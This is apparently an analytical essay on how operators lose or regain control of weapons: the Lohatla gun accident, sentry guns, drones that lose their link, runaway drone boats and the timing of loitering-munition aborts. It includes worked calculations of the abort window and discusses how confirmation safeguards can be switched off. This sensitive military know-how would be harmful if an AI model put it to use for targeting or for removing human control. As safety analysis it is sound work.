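In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the exercise to parliament. Eight twin-barrelled Oerlikon guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and fired at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. In electric mode, a computer keeps the gun's movement within boundaries. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun at the target and clamps the barrel in position. That morning the gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others continued, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left, along the line, and one barrel fired a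 burst. The burst struck the next gun and hit soldiers from all the crews beyond.

Early press accounts made the accident sound like a robot out of control. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "computerised" gun that fired hundreds of shells until its two 250-round magazines were empty. ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch, although the military's spokesman said that people assumed the problem was mechanical.

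The strongest case for a computer fault came from Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence company and had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air defence artillery in the 1990s. He told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials, once knocking down the steel poles and rope meant to restrain it. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control of this model. His account was a good reason to examine the software, but it concerned other firings more than a decade earlier. Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's thought a mechanical failure more likely. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he suggested that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and spun the turret.

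The official finding matched O'Halloran's account in the general kind of cause but gave a different mechanism. In January 2008 Lekota told reporters that a board of inquiry, headed by a retired general, had traced the accident to a broken connection on gun 124 between the lever that selects hand or motor drive and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, adds that 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but according to Lekota the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board wanted the guns inspected, redesigned and retested before the army relied on them. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the police investigation also found no software fault and that both inquiries rejected negligence.

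With the connection broken, the lever may have been set to "hand" while the motor could still turn the gun. This is an inference, because Lekota's summary did not trace the movement step by step. If it is right, the crew were mistaken about the gun's mode through no fault of their own, since they relied on the lever to know it. Both modes also depend on the selector, so a designer who treats manual operation as an independent backup to the automatic system has to consider what happens when the selector breaks.

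Two days before the accident, another battery had fired between 500 and 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble. Eight guns picked at random from the 48 would have had about an 87% chance of including at least one with a sheared pin. A gun with this defect could therefore probably keep working for some time, so a successful firing exercise was poor evidence that its selector was sound.

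Lekota also did not explain why the clamp had failed to keep the barrel still in manual mode, as it should have. Young, who had first suspected software, now argued that there must have been negligence because the gun apparently lacked *end-stops*, physical barriers that keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc. He said these would also have disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. His criticism is reasonable whichever part broke first, because a physical barrier works wherever the lever is set, whereas the computerised boundaries Lekota described were part of electric mode. But Young was relying on the information then available, and the full report, which could have answered him, was not public.

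Eight days before Lekota's briefing, Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) described opposition anger that the board had completed its report but the minister had not released it. The report was still secret under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* cites her reply to parliament that the chief of the defence force would brief her personally on the findings if she asked. The public therefore knows the mechanical explanation mainly through a minister's summary. That explanation is much better evidence than the first-day reports because it is specific and the sheared pins on other guns support it, but outsiders still cannot check how the board ruled out software or dealt with the clamp.

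The evidence indicates that a manual mode has parts that can fail, but one accident is not enough to show whether manual or automatic operation is safer overall.

### Why nobody at Lohatla could stop the gun

The Patriot shootdowns left unclear how much physical access would help a crew whose weapon fired against their wishes. At Lohatla, people stood beside such a weapon, and Hosken and colleagues describe an officer who risked her life trying to stop it.

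Accounts of the burst differ. Lekota's published statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while Engelbrecht gives eight in two seconds. A news agency report of the speech, in Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), gives the burst's length as an eighth of a second. This is almost certainly an error, because firing even 15 shots in that time would require a rate of 120 a second from one barrel, and a modern Phalanx fires 75 a second.

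Even two seconds would have been too short for a person to understand what was happening, reach a switch and cut the power. Only something already in place, such as a barrier, could have limited the damage. Physical access to the switch would have been more useful if the gun had fired for half a minute, as the first reports implied.

### The sentry guns

South Korea's sentry guns have no crew at the gun. Samsung Techwin, now Hanwha Aerospace, developed the SGR-A1 with Korea University to help soldiers guard the demilitarized zone, the 250-kilometre strip between North and South Korea. The project started in 2003 and produced prototypes in 2006. The gun uses a thermal camera to detect people and a laser rangefinder with an infrared lamp to follow them. It has other cameras for surveillance, tracking and zoom. It can detect a target up to about 4 km away by day and 2 km at night, and can carry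 a machine gun or a grenade launcher.

The system identifies people crudely, by their location and an access code, without judging whether they are combatants. It treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and asks for the code, which it checks by voice recognition. If the person does not give the code quickly, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its other weapons. A defector does not know the code, and a wounded soldier may be unable to say it. An operator can override the system and speak to the person through a microphone and loudspeaker.

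Accounts conflict over whether the gun can fire without a soldier. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described two settings, one in which a soldier fires and one that is "fully-automatic (autonomous)". The Atlantic, the BBC and NBC later described the gun in similar terms. Samsung Techwin's spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, denied this in 2010, saying that the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures".

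Neither the manufacturer's denial nor the news reports settle whether the gun could fire automatically. The manufacturer knew the design best but had an obvious interest in giving a reassuring answer, and the news reports may all rely on the same few descriptions. The prototype might also have differed from the deployed gun, or the army might not have allowed everything the hardware could do. South Korea keeps the number of deployed guns secret, which makes an independent check even harder. Automatic fire is therefore best treated as a reported capability that the maker disputes.

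The South Korean company DoDAAM unveiled the Super aEgis II in December 2010, and facilities in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates use it. The gun uses thermal imaging to lock on to vehicles or people up to 3 km away, by day or night, and gives a spoken warning before it fires. It can fire by itself, but DoDAAM says that all its customers have had it set up to require human confirmation. This suggests that buyers who can choose, and who bear the consequences, want a person to approve each shot. But the claim comes from the seller and describes the guns' setup at one time, and customers may later change it.

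Their choice makes sense given the time condition. A person running at 5 m/s needs 10 minutes to cover 3 km, and a vehicle at 20 m/s needs two and a half. Israel's Sentry Tech guns on the Gaza border, which have shot dozens of people, require a human command to fire. Israeli sources say the approval process can take less than two minutes. In two minutes the runner covers 600 metres and the vehicle 2.4 km, so an operator who starts the process when a target first comes into range can usually finish in time. The need for speed that justifies automatic fire on a warship hardly applies to one person on foot. The case for automatic fire is stronger if a large force attacks at once or cuts the cable to the operator.

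### When the gun's camera is the faulty sensor

Requiring a remote operator to confirm each shot helps only if the operator can see something the gun's software has missed. On a sentry gun, the operator often looks through the same camera the software uses, so dirt, glare or a fault may mislead both. The operator may still be better at recognising a child or raised hands in a good picture, but cannot recover details the camera did not record.

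An operator can easily test for some faults from a distance. If the picture seems frozen, the operator can turn the gun and see whether the view changes. The operator can also check the camera's alignment and the rangefinder by pointing the gun at a landmark whose direction and distance are known. Alignment between the camera and the barrel is harder to check without firing. The bullets may therefore miss even when the picture is sharp, since an error of one degree puts them about 17 metres off at 1 km and 52 metres off at 3 km.

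Several cameras on one gun provide some protection, because a daylight image may show what a thermal image does not. But fog can degrade all of them, and a power failure can disable the whole mount. Sources away from the gun provide better evidence. The operator of a Sentry Tech gun also receives information from ground sensors, radar, drones and crewed aircraft. A neighbouring gun could provide a second view, and on a guarded border a patrol can go and look.

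The operator can also use the loudspeaker and microphone as a check. If the operator tells a figure to stop and it stops, the picture is probably live and the figure can hear. If it keeps walking, the operator learns much less, because the loudspeaker may be broken or the person may be deaf or unable to understand the language.

A sentry gun whose camera fails a check should normally hold fire and alert the operator, because an intruder on foot, unlike a missile approaching a ship, leaves time to respond another way.

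### Can someone remove the safeguard?

A software setting on the Super aEgis II determines whether a human must confirm before the gun fires. Requiring confirmation does not remove the gun's ability to fire automatically. Anyone with sufficient access to the software, including the customer, the manufacturer or a network intruder, could presumably change the setting. An army under heavy attack might have a strong reason to turn off confirmation, for instance if its operators could not keep up.

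Officials can also trust a software safeguard that fails. In the Yugiri case, the gun shot down a plane, though Japanese officials said the gun's programming should have prevented this.

A manufacturer can make it harder to remove the operator's control over firing by leaving the automatic firing function out of the guns it sells, or by adding a separate circuit that only the operator's command can close. An owner could still rewrite the software or rewire the gun. Rewiring takes a technician and time at every gun, and an inspector can find it, whereas a software change could reach every connected gun at once and might leave no visible sign on the outside. Hardware also needs inspection because a physical interlock may fail if nobody maintains it, as the sheared pins in South Africa's guns show.

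Software limits still have a practical advantage because a commander can adapt them quickly. Guns that shoot at drones may need more freedom than guns that face people. In May 2025 Ukraine presented Sky Sentinel, a radar-guided machine-gun turret that had shot down an attack drone without human input. If such a turret can also engage people on the ground, its owners need to limit automatic fire to airborne targets, and someone has to control who can lift that limit.

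Outsiders may not be able to tell by looking whether a gun requires human confirmation to fire, and a demonstration with confirmation does not rule out a setting without it. To settle the dispute over the SGR-A1, an inspector would need access to the software and firing circuit of the deployed guns, and would have to check them again after each update.

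## Uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that lose contact

If a sentry gun's camera fails, a patrol can go and look, because the gun stays where it is. An aircraft that loses its radio or satellite link may be flying at 300 km/h, and nobody can steer it until the link returns. Its safe state therefore has to be a plan stored on board before the link fails.

### How lost-link logic works

The details vary by vehicle, but the software usually detects a lost link with a timer. The control station sends regular signals, called heartbeats, and each one resets the timer. If the timer runs out, the software treats the link as lost and tries to reconnect, perhaps through a spare radio or another satellite, while the vehicle holds its course or circles. If that fails, the software carries out a stored plan. An aircraft might climb, fly to a holding point by a route that avoids mountains, wait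 there for a set time, then return to base and land itself. If it can't reach a runway, it may have to end its flight on purpose over empty ground. A boat or ground vehicle usually stops.

The length of the timer is a compromise. Links often drop out for a few seconds, for example when an aircraft banks and its body blocks the antenna. A very short timer would send the aircraft home after many of these harmless interruptions. But with a 60-second timer, an aircraft flying at 80 m/s travels 4.8 km on its last command before it reacts.

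Climbing helps the aircraft reconnect because hills and the curve of the Earth block most of the radio signals that drones use. Over flat ground, the greatest distance at which an aircraft can receive a ground station directly is roughly

distance in km = 4.1 × √(height in metres).

At 100 m the limit is 41 km, and at 1,000 m it is 130 km.

When contact returns, the crew still has to take back control. The aircraft has moved, it may be in a different mode, and the link may drop again. An operator who sends a command without first checking where the aircraft is and what it is doing could steer it into a hillside.

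### What the stored plan assumes

The aircraft needs accurate position data to fly home. It is risky to assume it has that data if jamming has cut the link, and a navigation fault can itself cut the link. *False Navigation Data Caused Global Hawk to Nosedive, Break Apart* (2018) describes a 2017 crash in which bad data upset the aircraft's flight, and it lost its links as it dived.

The aircraft also needs enough fuel to fly the route in whatever wind it meets. A 400 km flight back to base takes two hours at 200 km/h, but 2 hours 40 minutes against a 50 km/h headwind. A plan that was sound at take-off may no longer work by mid-mission, so the crew has to keep updating it while the link still works.

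A drone without a link can also endanger other aircraft, because it can't follow instructions from air traffic control. Controllers can clear a path for it only if they know its stored route and the drone follows it, so flying a predictable route may matter more than taking the shortest way home.

Whether an aircraft is armed affects where it can acceptably go after losing contact. If an armed aircraft landed itself at an emergency airfield, as the Global Hawk does, people there might not be expecting live missiles. Manufacturers build some loitering munitions to continue an attack without a link, but an aircraft returning home has no reason to keep its weapons ready to fire.

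Above all, the plan depends on everything except the link still working. On 20 April 2009, a US Predator drone carrying a Hellfire missile lost its return link, which sends data from the aircraft to its crew. The aircraft did not return to base, and a team recovered the wreckage the next day, downwind of its last reported position (U.S. Air Force, 2009). Three weeks later, another Predator lost the same link and disappeared, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009). In September 2017, a third vanished after its satellite link failed, and investigators could not determine why the link had failed (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*).

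In cases like these, the lost link may have been a symptom of another failure. A loss of electrical power, for instance, could shut down both the radio and the computer that holds the lost-link plan. Three crashes are too few to show how often such plans fail, but they mean that a crew whose screen goes blank can't assume the aircraft is returning.

### A Reaper heading for the border

On 13 September 2009, a US MQ-9 Reaper was flying a combat mission over Afghanistan when its operators lost control of it. Harwood explains in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* that they could no longer connect to the aircraft or send it commands. The Reaper stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. According to United States Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), a crewed aircraft then took "proactive measures" to bring it down in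 a remote area, where it hit a mountainside. The Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

Almost a year later, the New York Times reported more details from military documents published by WikiLeaks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's summary of that report, the Reaper was armed, and its operators had tried repeatedly to regain control. Commanders sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram as a last resort, and it fired a missile at the Reaper before the drone could enter Tajikistan.

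The Air Force told Harwood that it would investigate but not speculate on the cause, so it is unclear whether the Reaper failed to start its stored plan or followed a wrong plan. Either way, its course was no longer acceptable and nobody could correct it by radio.

Commanders chose to have a fighter destroy the drone. That was safe for people in Tajikistan and kept an armed American aircraft from crossing an international border without permission. It was safe for people in northern Afghanistan only because the fighter could bring the drone down where hardly anyone lived. The operators had already tried the ordinary ways of regaining control, so the only effective override left was for another aircraft's crew to bring it down.

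That override also has a time limit. Suppose a drone is 100 km from the fighter's base and flying directly away at 300 km/h. The fighter needs 15 minutes to get airborne and then flies at 900 km/h. By take-off the gap has grown to 175 km, and it closes at 600 km/h, so the fighter catches up about 32 minutes after the order, when the drone has flown about 160 km. Every ten minutes that the operators spend trying to reconnect before requesting the fighter adds 75 km to the distance the drone flies before it is caught. Commanders may therefore have to send the fighter while there is still a good chance of regaining control, and call it back if the link returns.

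### A helicopter that did not turn back

The Fire Scout is an uncrewed US Navy helicopter that weighs up to 3,150 pounds. On 2 August 2010, operators lost the link to one about 75 minutes into a test flight from Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said a program should have made it return to the airfield immediately and land. Instead it flew 23 miles north-northwest, into the restricted airspace around Washington.

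FlightGlobal reports that operators regained control after they moved to another ground control station. This took about 30 minutes according to IEEE Spectrum, citing the New York Times, but 20 according to Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington*, citing CNN. The helicopter was then about 40 miles from the capital, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. At the average speed implied by those times, it would have needed another 35 to 50 minutes to fly straight to the city. The authorities knew whose aircraft it was and came close to sending fighters.

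The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), citing a Navy captain's statement to Aviation Week, adds that the error combined with a user's action. The helicopter was a surveillance aircraft under test and its return routine failed, so the headline exaggerates the incident.

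The designers had chosen a good safe state for people near the base and in Washington, but the helicopter did not enter it. Instead, the distance to the city and a working second control station protected people. An operator regained control, which the Reaper's operators had been unable to do. A spare station can help if the fault is on the ground, but not if the aircraft's receiver is dead.

The Navy restricted the Fire Scout's operations and updated its software. The aircraft flew again on 10 October, and FlightGlobal reports that the type then exceeded 1,000 hours of flight tests. That total is weak evidence that the return routine works, because the routine runs only when the link fails. If the link failed once every 50 hours, 1,000 hours would exercise the routine 20 times. An error that appeared in one link failure out of 20 would then have about a 36% chance of going unnoticed. To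 test a lost-link plan properly, engineers need to cut the link deliberately, many times and at difficult moments.

### A termination signal for the wrong aircraft

Test ranges often require an uncrewed aircraft to carry a *flight termination system*, which lets a safety officer on the ground bring the aircraft down if it heads somewhere dangerous. Such a system could have stopped a runaway like the Fire Scout before it left the test area, but it also means that a radio signal can destroy an aircraft that is working properly.

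On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk flying at 41,000 feet over the California desert rolled onto its back and dived into the ground. Its termination system had shut down the engine, erased classified data and set the control surfaces for a spiral dive, according to Time magazine. More than 100 miles away, another Air Force team was trying out the termination command while preparing for a different Global Hawk test.

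The aircraft's height made the mistake possible. The programme manager at Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, told the journalist Norris that the Global Hawk was high enough to pick up the other team's signal from more than 250 km away. By the formula above, an aircraft at 41,000 feet (12,500 m) can receive signals from about 460 km away over flat ground. Below about 3,700 m, the curve of the Earth would have blocked the signal from a transmitter 250 km away. Climbing to get back within range of its own station also brings a lost aircraft within range of other people's stations.

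The crash also began with a kind of lost link. The accident board found that the aircraft had lost the signal from its own base at Edwards and started to receive the next strongest, which was the termination signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada (Associated Press, 1999). The two bases belonged to separate training areas, and FlightGlobal notes that users had to coordinate frequencies only within one area. Users could therefore follow the rules and still transmit a destruct command to someone else's aircraft. An Air Force officer said that no one was to blame.

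NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that the aircraft received both an arm command and a destruct command. Requiring two commands protects against a single slip, but it gave no protection here because both came from the same wrong source. A code unique to each aircraft would be a better safeguard, since the receiver could ignore commands meant for other aircraft. But a safety officer without the right code could not stop a runaway aircraft. This is a realistic worry, because the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had not loaded some of its identification codes.

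The range had chosen a dive into the desert as the safe state because it protects people on the ground when an aircraft is out of control over an empty range. But this aircraft was working properly, so the dive destroyed $45 million worth of equipment for no benefit. The same signal could have killed people if the aircraft had been over a town. Termination is meant to be irreversible, so no operator could have regained control, and the F-16 pilot, who was close enough to see what happened, could not intervene.

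After the crash, the Air Force changed the Global Hawk's flight procedures and stopped using that signal system. A termination command should be hard to block and hard to trigger by mistake, but improving one often worsens the other. An abort that only makes an aircraft turn back can be made easier to trigger, because a mistaken abort does little harm.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

For a ground vehicle, the obvious safe state is to stop. Russia tested its Uran-9 in Syria, a 12-ton combat vehicle with a 30 mm gun and anti-tank missiles that an operator drives and fires by radio. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg, according to the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank.

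The designers had intended a control range of several kilometres, but among low buildings the average was 300 to 500 metres. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. A translation of the findings on the blog btvtinfo (2019) also lists six firing delays and one failure of the gun, eight faults in the missile launch circuits, and two failures of the sight's thermal camera. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports the conclusion that the vehicle could not perform its assigned tasks.

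These figures are better evidence than most claims about weapon failures because they were presented by a researcher from the ministry that wanted the vehicle. But they are counts without hours of operation, so they don't give a failure rate.

"Loss of control" is also ambiguous, as Task & Purpose points out, though it thinks the vehicle probably stopped working and did not drive off by itself. The only sensible design would have been to stop at once when contact was lost. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, gives the vehicle's off-road speed as 15 miles per hour, or 6.7 m/s. A Uran-9 that kept moving through a one-minute interruption could travel 400 metres, about as far as its whole control range in a town. A timer long enough to ignore all 17 short losses would therefore be far too long for a moving vehicle.

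However, stopping does not disarm the Uran-9, which could fire only while stationary, according to btvtinfo's list. To be safe when the link fails, the vehicle needs two separate commands to take effect, one for the wheels or tracks and one for the weapons. UNITED24 Media also credits it with some ability to operate after a lost link and to attack enemies without manual direction. The outlet has an interest in how readers see Russian weapons, and its list does not show which of these functions the Syrian vehicles used.

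If the vehicle did stop and hold fire, that was safe for civilians nearby but not for the soldiers who relied on its gun. An armed vehicle that sits in a street for an hour and a half is also easy to destroy or capture. Operators regained control within a minute in most of the recorded losses. In the two long ones, somebody could in principle have walked the 500 metres to the vehicle in about six minutes, but they could be killed on the way in a street where armies prefer to send a robot.

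A restored link is less useful when other faults remain. An operator who regains control at night with a failed thermal camera can drive and shoot but may not be able to see what is in front of the gun.

### Boats that stopped

An uncrewed boat with its engine idling can be less safe than it looks, even though it floats and needs no runway. The US Navy's tests of small drone boats in 2025 showed this. Many of the boats belonged to Replicator, a Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of drones quickly.

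In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, software from the company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same report, says more than a dozen idled. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them to shore through the night until nine the next morning. The words "automatically idled" suggest that stopping was a programmed response, so the fallback may have worked as designed after another part of the software failed.

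According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril acknowledged that several boats had to be towed in because of a software fault, and said that engineers fixed it before testing resumed. The company argued that large trials are the right place to discover such problems and that journalists had picked out a handful of failures from thousands of tests a year. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. But in a follow-up report seen by the Journal, four sailors accused the company's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force" if nobody corrected the software configuration at once.

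Anduril's general point is fair, because a test that never fails teaches little, but it doesn't answer the sailors' complaint about how the trial put people at risk and what the company had told them. A dozen idle boats are much more than a dozen times as troublesome as one. If three towboats each need two hours to bring in a boat and return, they take two hours to clear one idle boat but eight to clear 12. The boats still waiting drift, and at half a metre per second a boat travels more than 14 km in eight hours. Because the boats share their software, one fault can stop many of them at once and occupy all the towboats.

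Idling protected anyone whom a boat under faulty control might have rammed, but it was less safe for other vessels in the dark and for the crews who had to attach towlines. The operators could not restore control remotely in time to avoid the tow.

Two months later, another boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat struck its starboard side, jumped over the deck and landed in the water beyond. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, which two sources verified, according to Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). In the footage, the moving boat approaches at high speed and hits a wave before riding over the other, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

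The collision is therefore well established, but its cause is uncertain. One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had combined, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and the boats' builders, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, declined to comment. Two other unnamed people said that the Pentagon had paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris referred questions about the contract to the Pentagon and said that it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

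It is also unclear whether the first boat stopped because of a programmed fallback or broke down, but the danger to the boat behind is much the same either way. A stationary boat is safe only if everything around it can detect it and steer clear. At 15 m/s, a boat that detects an obstacle 100 metres ahead has less than 7 seconds before impact. An operator watching a stalled boat on a screen and trying to restart it may not be looking at the other boat at all. Regaining control of the stalled boat would have taken too long, and the quickest remedy was probably to stop or turn the moving one. A designer who makes "stop" the fallback for one boat in a group therefore needs a rule that slows the others down or keeps them away.

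### A boat that started

On 23 June 2025, in a harbour in southern California, a support boat was towing a drone boat out to sea. The drone boat was supposed to stay passive, but its engine came on, and it accelerated past the towboat and capsized it, putting the towboat's captain in the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy confirmed the accident to DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) and attributed it to an "inadvertent command". It did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault, and it would not confirm the type of boat. Unnamed sources told Reuters that BlackSea had built the drone boat.

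Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller account. The drone was in neutral, with its autonomy mode off, because nobody was supposed to enable that mode until the boats were well out at sea. According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. The drone ran software from L3Harris, which defended the software and said the operator was not its employee.

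Once in autonomy mode, the drone had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, including the towboat it was tied to. If the towline was shorter than 80 metres, as seems likely in a harbour, the drone could not follow this rule however it steered. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side across the towboat's bow. The rule was meant to prevent collisions, but it caused the capsizing because its designers had assumed open water. After the captain fell in, the drone turned back towards him, and another towboat's captain put his own vessel between them. The incident lasted three minutes.

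Three minutes is much longer than the seconds available in most of the earlier cases. The captain was a few metres from the drone and could see exactly what it was doing, but he had no way to take control of it. The command that started it came from the dock, while the person in danger was on the water. The safe state, neutral with autonomy locked, was the right one for him, but a single mistaken message from elsewhere could cancel it. As with the Global Hawk, the radio channel worked perfectly, but the command sent over it was wrong.

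Engineers then added a physical button to block such accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. The button puts some of the control near the danger, and the display lets a nearby captain see that a boat has left passive mode before it moves. Manson reports that Replicator's creators were still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

The Navy has since moved on to larger vessels. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy announced contracts in September 2026 with three companies for 30 medium drone vessels at around $40 million each. A month later, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reported a first deployment. BlackSea's drone boats are 16 feet long, and a harbour towboat can bring one back. A much larger vessel that stops in mid-ocean may be days from the nearest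 tug, in the path of ships that expect it to move. It will need a fallback between full operation and a dead stop, such as steering slowly on a fixed course with lights and radio warnings, and a crew that can reach it when the fallback fails.

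## Loitering munitions: calling off an attack and carrying on without a link

A loitering munition that loses contact in the middle of a dive will hit something within seconds, whereas a drone boat can idle until somebody tows it home. The munition's designers therefore have to decide beforehand whether it should still hit its target. Most types on the market let an operator call off an attack while the link works. In Ukraine, where jamming often breaks the link, armies increasingly use drones that can finish the attack without it.

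### Where an operator can step in

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) divides a munition's flight into launch, navigation, loitering and attack. It catalogues 24 types and finds that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as having a human in the loop. The operator of a recent type chooses the area where the munition will circle, can redirect it on the way, inspects the target through its camera before approving the attack, and can abort if something changes.

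Very little is lost if the operator aborts before the dive begins, because the munition still has height and room to turn. Even after an abort during the dive, the Harop, an Israeli munition that can stay up for nine hours, can return to circling and attack something else later, according to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022). Unlike a Patriot crew, which loses the missile if it aborts in flight, a Harop operator who has doubts can break off and take another look, usually losing only a few minutes if the target was genuine.

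### The last moment for an abort

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which makes the Harop, announced a smaller munition called the Mini Harpy in 2019. Janes quotes the company's claim that it gives operators "control up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". No diving weapon can do that literally, because the munition needs room to turn on top of the usual delays of remote control. If it is diving in a straight line, an event can still lead to a successful abort only while the distance to the target is at least

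speed × (image delay + reaction time + command delay) + room to pull out.

The room to pull out depends on the speed, on how sharply the munition can turn and on θ, the angle between its path and the ground. Over flat ground it is

tan(θ/2) × speed² ÷ turning acceleration.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a munition dives at 45° and 100 m/s and can turn at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. The picture reaches the operator half a second late, the operator takes 2 s to notice a problem and press the abort button, and the command takes another half second to arrive. The munition travels 300 m during those 3 s and needs another 207 m to pull out, or 507 m in all, so the operator can't save anyone who appears less than 5.1 s before impact. A child running at 5 m/s covers 25 m in that time, enough to come out of a doorway and reach a parked vehicle.

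A perfect link would save only one second. Halving the speed reduces the distance to 202 m, but the time only to 4 s, because the operator takes just as long to react. A vertical dive at the original speed raises the distance to 800 m and the time to 8 s, so the operator has to decide earlier in a steep attack. The calculation leaves no clearance, as the munition would skim the ground some 200 m beyond the target, and in a town it would need more height. If the operator can disarm the warhead, the munition doesn't have to turn and 300 m is enough, but it still hits the ground at 100 m/s. The operator therefore has to take the last careful look at the target before the dive or early in it.

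An operator who attacks with several munitions at once has less time to check each one. Bode and Watts cite a claim by the Polish manufacturer WB Group that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. If ten munitions with the performance in the example started 15-second dives together, the operator would have just under 12 s to check the pictures and still be able to abort. At 2 s per picture, the operator could check five of the ten.

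### Harpy and Harop

IAI's older Harpy attacks radars. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget", and IAI says armed forces can launch it without knowing where the target is. Bode and Watts write that people choose the area to search and the radio frequencies to look for, and the Harpy picks the particular radar. If the radar's signal disappears, the weapon can break off the attack by itself and go back to circling.

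This abort needs no operator, but it responds only to a change in the radar signal. The signal shows only that a radar is transmitting, so a bus stopping next to the radar would not cause the Harpy to break off.

The Harop carries daylight and infrared cameras and a two-way radio link. Its operator chooses the target on video and approves the attack, and IAI's *HAROP* (2025) says the operator can abort it. The brochure also advertises immunity to satellite-navigation jamming, which would help the Harop determine its position but would not protect the radio link that carries the abort command.

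The difference between the two weapons makes some sense, because an operator has more mistakes to catch when the range of possible targets is wider. Fairly few kinds of object transmit on a military radar's frequencies. A camera can show almost anything, and IAI offers the Harop for use against boats, command posts, supply depots and tanks, some of which look like civilian objects. Fourteen of the 24 munitions that Bode and Watts catalogued can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people.

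The two designs have also converged. IAI developed a version of the Harpy with a data link, so that a person could designate its target remotely. The Mini Harpy has both a radar seeker and cameras, and IAI offers it with a human in the loop or fully autonomous "as an option". Bode and Watts could not verify which mode armed forces use for the Harpy or the Harop. As with the sentry guns, the hardware of a munition with both modes does not show who approved the shot.

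### Three rules for a broken link

The brochures describe what an operator can do while connected, but jamming can cut that connection in the middle of an attack. This has given Ukraine a strong reason to build weapons that can continue without an operator. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that its drones used AI to find and strike their targets after losing their signal. At that time, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, judged that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale. By January 2026, front-line units were increasingly using drones that complete the final stage of an attack without a person controlling them, according to Charter 97's *NYT*, a summary of New York Times reporting.

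In most of these "AI drones", the operator marks an object on the screen, and software follows it and steers towards it. If the link then fails, the software completes the attack the operator began. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that fully autonomous weapons remain rare in Ukraine and that drones use autonomy mainly for this final guidance, navigating through jamming and avoiding collisions.

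Designers can choose among three rules for a broken link: abort, continue only against the operator's chosen target, or let the software choose a new one. The rules differ most when the track jumps, meaning the software starts following a different object from the one the operator marked, as might happen when two similar vehicles pass each other.

A weapon that aborts when it loses its link is the safest against a jump, because it attacks only while somebody can see the picture and correct it. It still can't abort if the link fails too late in the attack. The munition in the 45° example needs 2.1 s to pull out, so if its software waits 1 s to be sure that the link has gone, it can't abort after a loss in the final 3.1 s. An abort also leaves the problem of where the live warhead comes down.

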